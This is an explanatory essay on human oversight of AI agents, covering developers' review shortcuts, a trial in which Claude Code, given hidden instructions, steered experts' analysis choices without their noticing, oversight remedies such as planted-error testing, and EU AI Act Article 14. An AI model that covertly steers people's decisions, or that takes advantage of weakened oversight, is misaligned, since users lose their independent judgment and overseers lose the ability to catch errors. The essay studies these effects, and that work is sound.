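Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorize, so the user has to keep track of a plan while it runs. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people. This is good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. A better reason for doubt is that people may adapt by becoming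 less careful, as had a third of the developers whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed about permission requests.

Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations and logs would help overseers to some extent, and some of their proposals are tools of this kind. But they point out that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and depend on the same critical thinking that they believe agents erode. An interface also can't shorten an overseer's shift or give them expertise they lack.

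The last objection is that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this assumes progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences can't ensure it because users like fluent, agreeable output even when it makes them less skeptical. They also argue that systems serving people with conflicting needs will inevitably fail at times. Still, even an imperfect agent could improve enough to outweigh the overseer's decline.

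### How experienced developers oversee agents

The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed in July and August 2025, did much of their oversight before the agent started:

| Stage | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before giving a task | Listed forbidden actions and wrote standing instructions for the agent | Several felt that they still had little control |
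| Planning | Wrote specifications with the agent, split up tasks, and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves | They couldn't tell how much detail the agent needed |
| While the agent worked | Rarely watched, but noticed signs such as an unusually long run | Corrections often failed, so they had to start again |
| Afterward | Read the changes and ran tests | They understood the code less well, and every fix meant another review |

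The developers relied on four shortcuts to get through the final review. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate guide to its work, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they lacked the expertise to judge its work. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

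Another person gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Their agreement is useful if the agents make different mistakes, but much less useful if they tend to make the same ones.

The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations because agents work too fast for exhaustive review to be practical. That seems right for prototypes, where several developers let the agent run with little supervision. But shortcuts aren't inevitable. One participant read and approved every line of serious production code because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked.

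The researchers interviewed each developer only once, so the interviews can't show that anyone's skills declined. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they rarely watched the agents. The study is also not independent support for the argument about degraded overseers, because Samir Passi is an author of both papers.

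### How agents shape experts' judgment

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, is common but not universal. People can also defer too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of radiologists. Access to the tool's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, partly because they often overrode its confident predictions.

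Both of these are errors only if there is a right answer, and many decisions that people keep for themselves have several defensible answers. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) examines the usual assumption that experts still make those decisions when an agent does the rest. The underlying paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomized trial with 50 people experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code analyzing an advisory program at a fictional farming cooperative.

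They had to make five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Those enrolled in the program |
| How to weight them | By production | Equally |
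| What to recommend | End the program | Expand it |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, without distorting the data, and to switch if the data clearly favored the other one. Participants didn't know about the coin flips.

On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent favored the other. The agent's own preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, which was not statistically significant (17 percentage points, *p* = 0.069). But in an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues describe as exploratory, the options assigned for the first four decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing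 the more common one would have been right 61% of the time.

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. When justifying their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many participants probably had no opinion yet, so the agent's preference became their starting point, which psychologists call anchoring.

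Both options were reasonable and the participants were new to farming, so following the agent wasn't in itself a mistake. They may also have done better work with its help. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 6% of analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. Differences between the two groups may account for some of that gap.

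The trial has limits. It used one task with made-up data, nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis, and the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The agent was also instructed to take sides. But without such instructions, an agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Teams that use the same model could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

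This complicates the case for involving people, which depends more on their preferences and judgment as agents become more skilled. If the agent suggests an afternoon visit because the museum is quieter then, the parent may agree and later remember it as their own idea. But a parent who knows about the nap is probably harder to sway than an analyst with no stake in a fictional farm. It would also help if the agent asked for the parent's preference before suggesting one.

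### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies for developers and employers and recommend combining several. Few of these remedies have been tested directly with people who oversee agents.

**Deliberate friction** makes people stop and think, for instance by asking what they are assuming when they approve something. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and two colleagues, 199 people made decisions about nutrition with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Designs that forced people to think, such as a delay before the advice appeared, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason not to build them. In 2026, Ahana Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on AI-written plans for writing tasks and found that asking people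 to examine a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most.

In one design in Buçinca's experiment, people recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change their mind. In Anthropic's trial, already having a position offered only partial protection, but participants had not necessarily written theirs down. A written record would at least show how often the agent changes someone's mind. Herdağdelen and colleagues also suggest that agents present the best case for each option.

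**Batch review** means the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together, so the person can judge related actions side by side. It is unsuitable for irreversible actions, and its effect on overseers' attention or skill is apparently untested.

Research on attention gives some support to breaks and rotation. William Helton and Paul Russell found in 2015 that rest restored people's performance on a monitoring task better than switching to another task did. Rotating a tired reviewer to a different agent may therefore help less than a break. Alternating between work with and without an agent could also preserve skills, but that would need to be tested separately.

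**Practice without the agent** goes back to Bainbridge, who suggested that operators take manual control for a short time each shift or train on a simulator. If tasks are similar, doing one in ten by hand loses about a tenth of the time an agent saves. That is a small loss if it preserves the skill, but it is unclear how much practice is enough.

**Measuring oversight** can show whether any of this works. One method is to plant known errors and count how many the overseer catches. Airports do this by inserting images of fake threats into baggage scans, and Anthropic used the same idea in its test of permission prompts. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may keep people alert. But judging one person takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. A simpler warning sign is faster reviews with an unchanged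 approval rate, though a reviewer who knows about this measure can wait before clicking. Mitchell and colleagues caution that employers could use such data to monitor workers for other purposes.

Most of these remedies depend on having an employer. For example, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from the approval. But a parent using an agent to buy museum tickets is both the overseer and the customer, and has no one to take turns with.

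### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as well as safety components of some regulated products, such as elevators. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but an agent that buys museum tickets is not, nor is a coding agent in ordinary use.

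The 2026 amendments delayed these rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
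- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match. In other cases, a company could use an automated approver for individual actions, but the article still requires a human overseer.

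An approval button alone would almost certainly not satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Suppose a hiring agent shows a recruiter the applicants it proposes to reject, with an "Approve" button below. The recruiter can refuse, which covers part of the power to override. But the recruiter can't use the button to learn the agent's limits or reasons, stop it partway through a task, or reverse last week's rejections.

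It is harder to say whether an approval button would be enough if it came with clear reasons, a working stop control and training. Article 14 mostly concerns what the system enables people to do and doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch, so a provider could argue that a recruiter who approved everything had the means to do better. But the article also calls for effective oversight, and a design would be hard to call effective if most trained recruiters missed serious errors planted in it.

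Making people aware of automation bias may also achieve little. An on-screen warning might technically meet that requirement, but most participants in Anthropic's trial never mentioned the agent's influence, and developers who knew of security incidents were no more careful with approvals than others. In a 2022 paper that Mitchell and colleagues cite, the policy researcher Ben Green argued that people often can't provide the oversight such rules assign them, and that their presence can make a flawed system look acceptable. The recruiter might then take the blame for rejections that the agent had in effect decided.
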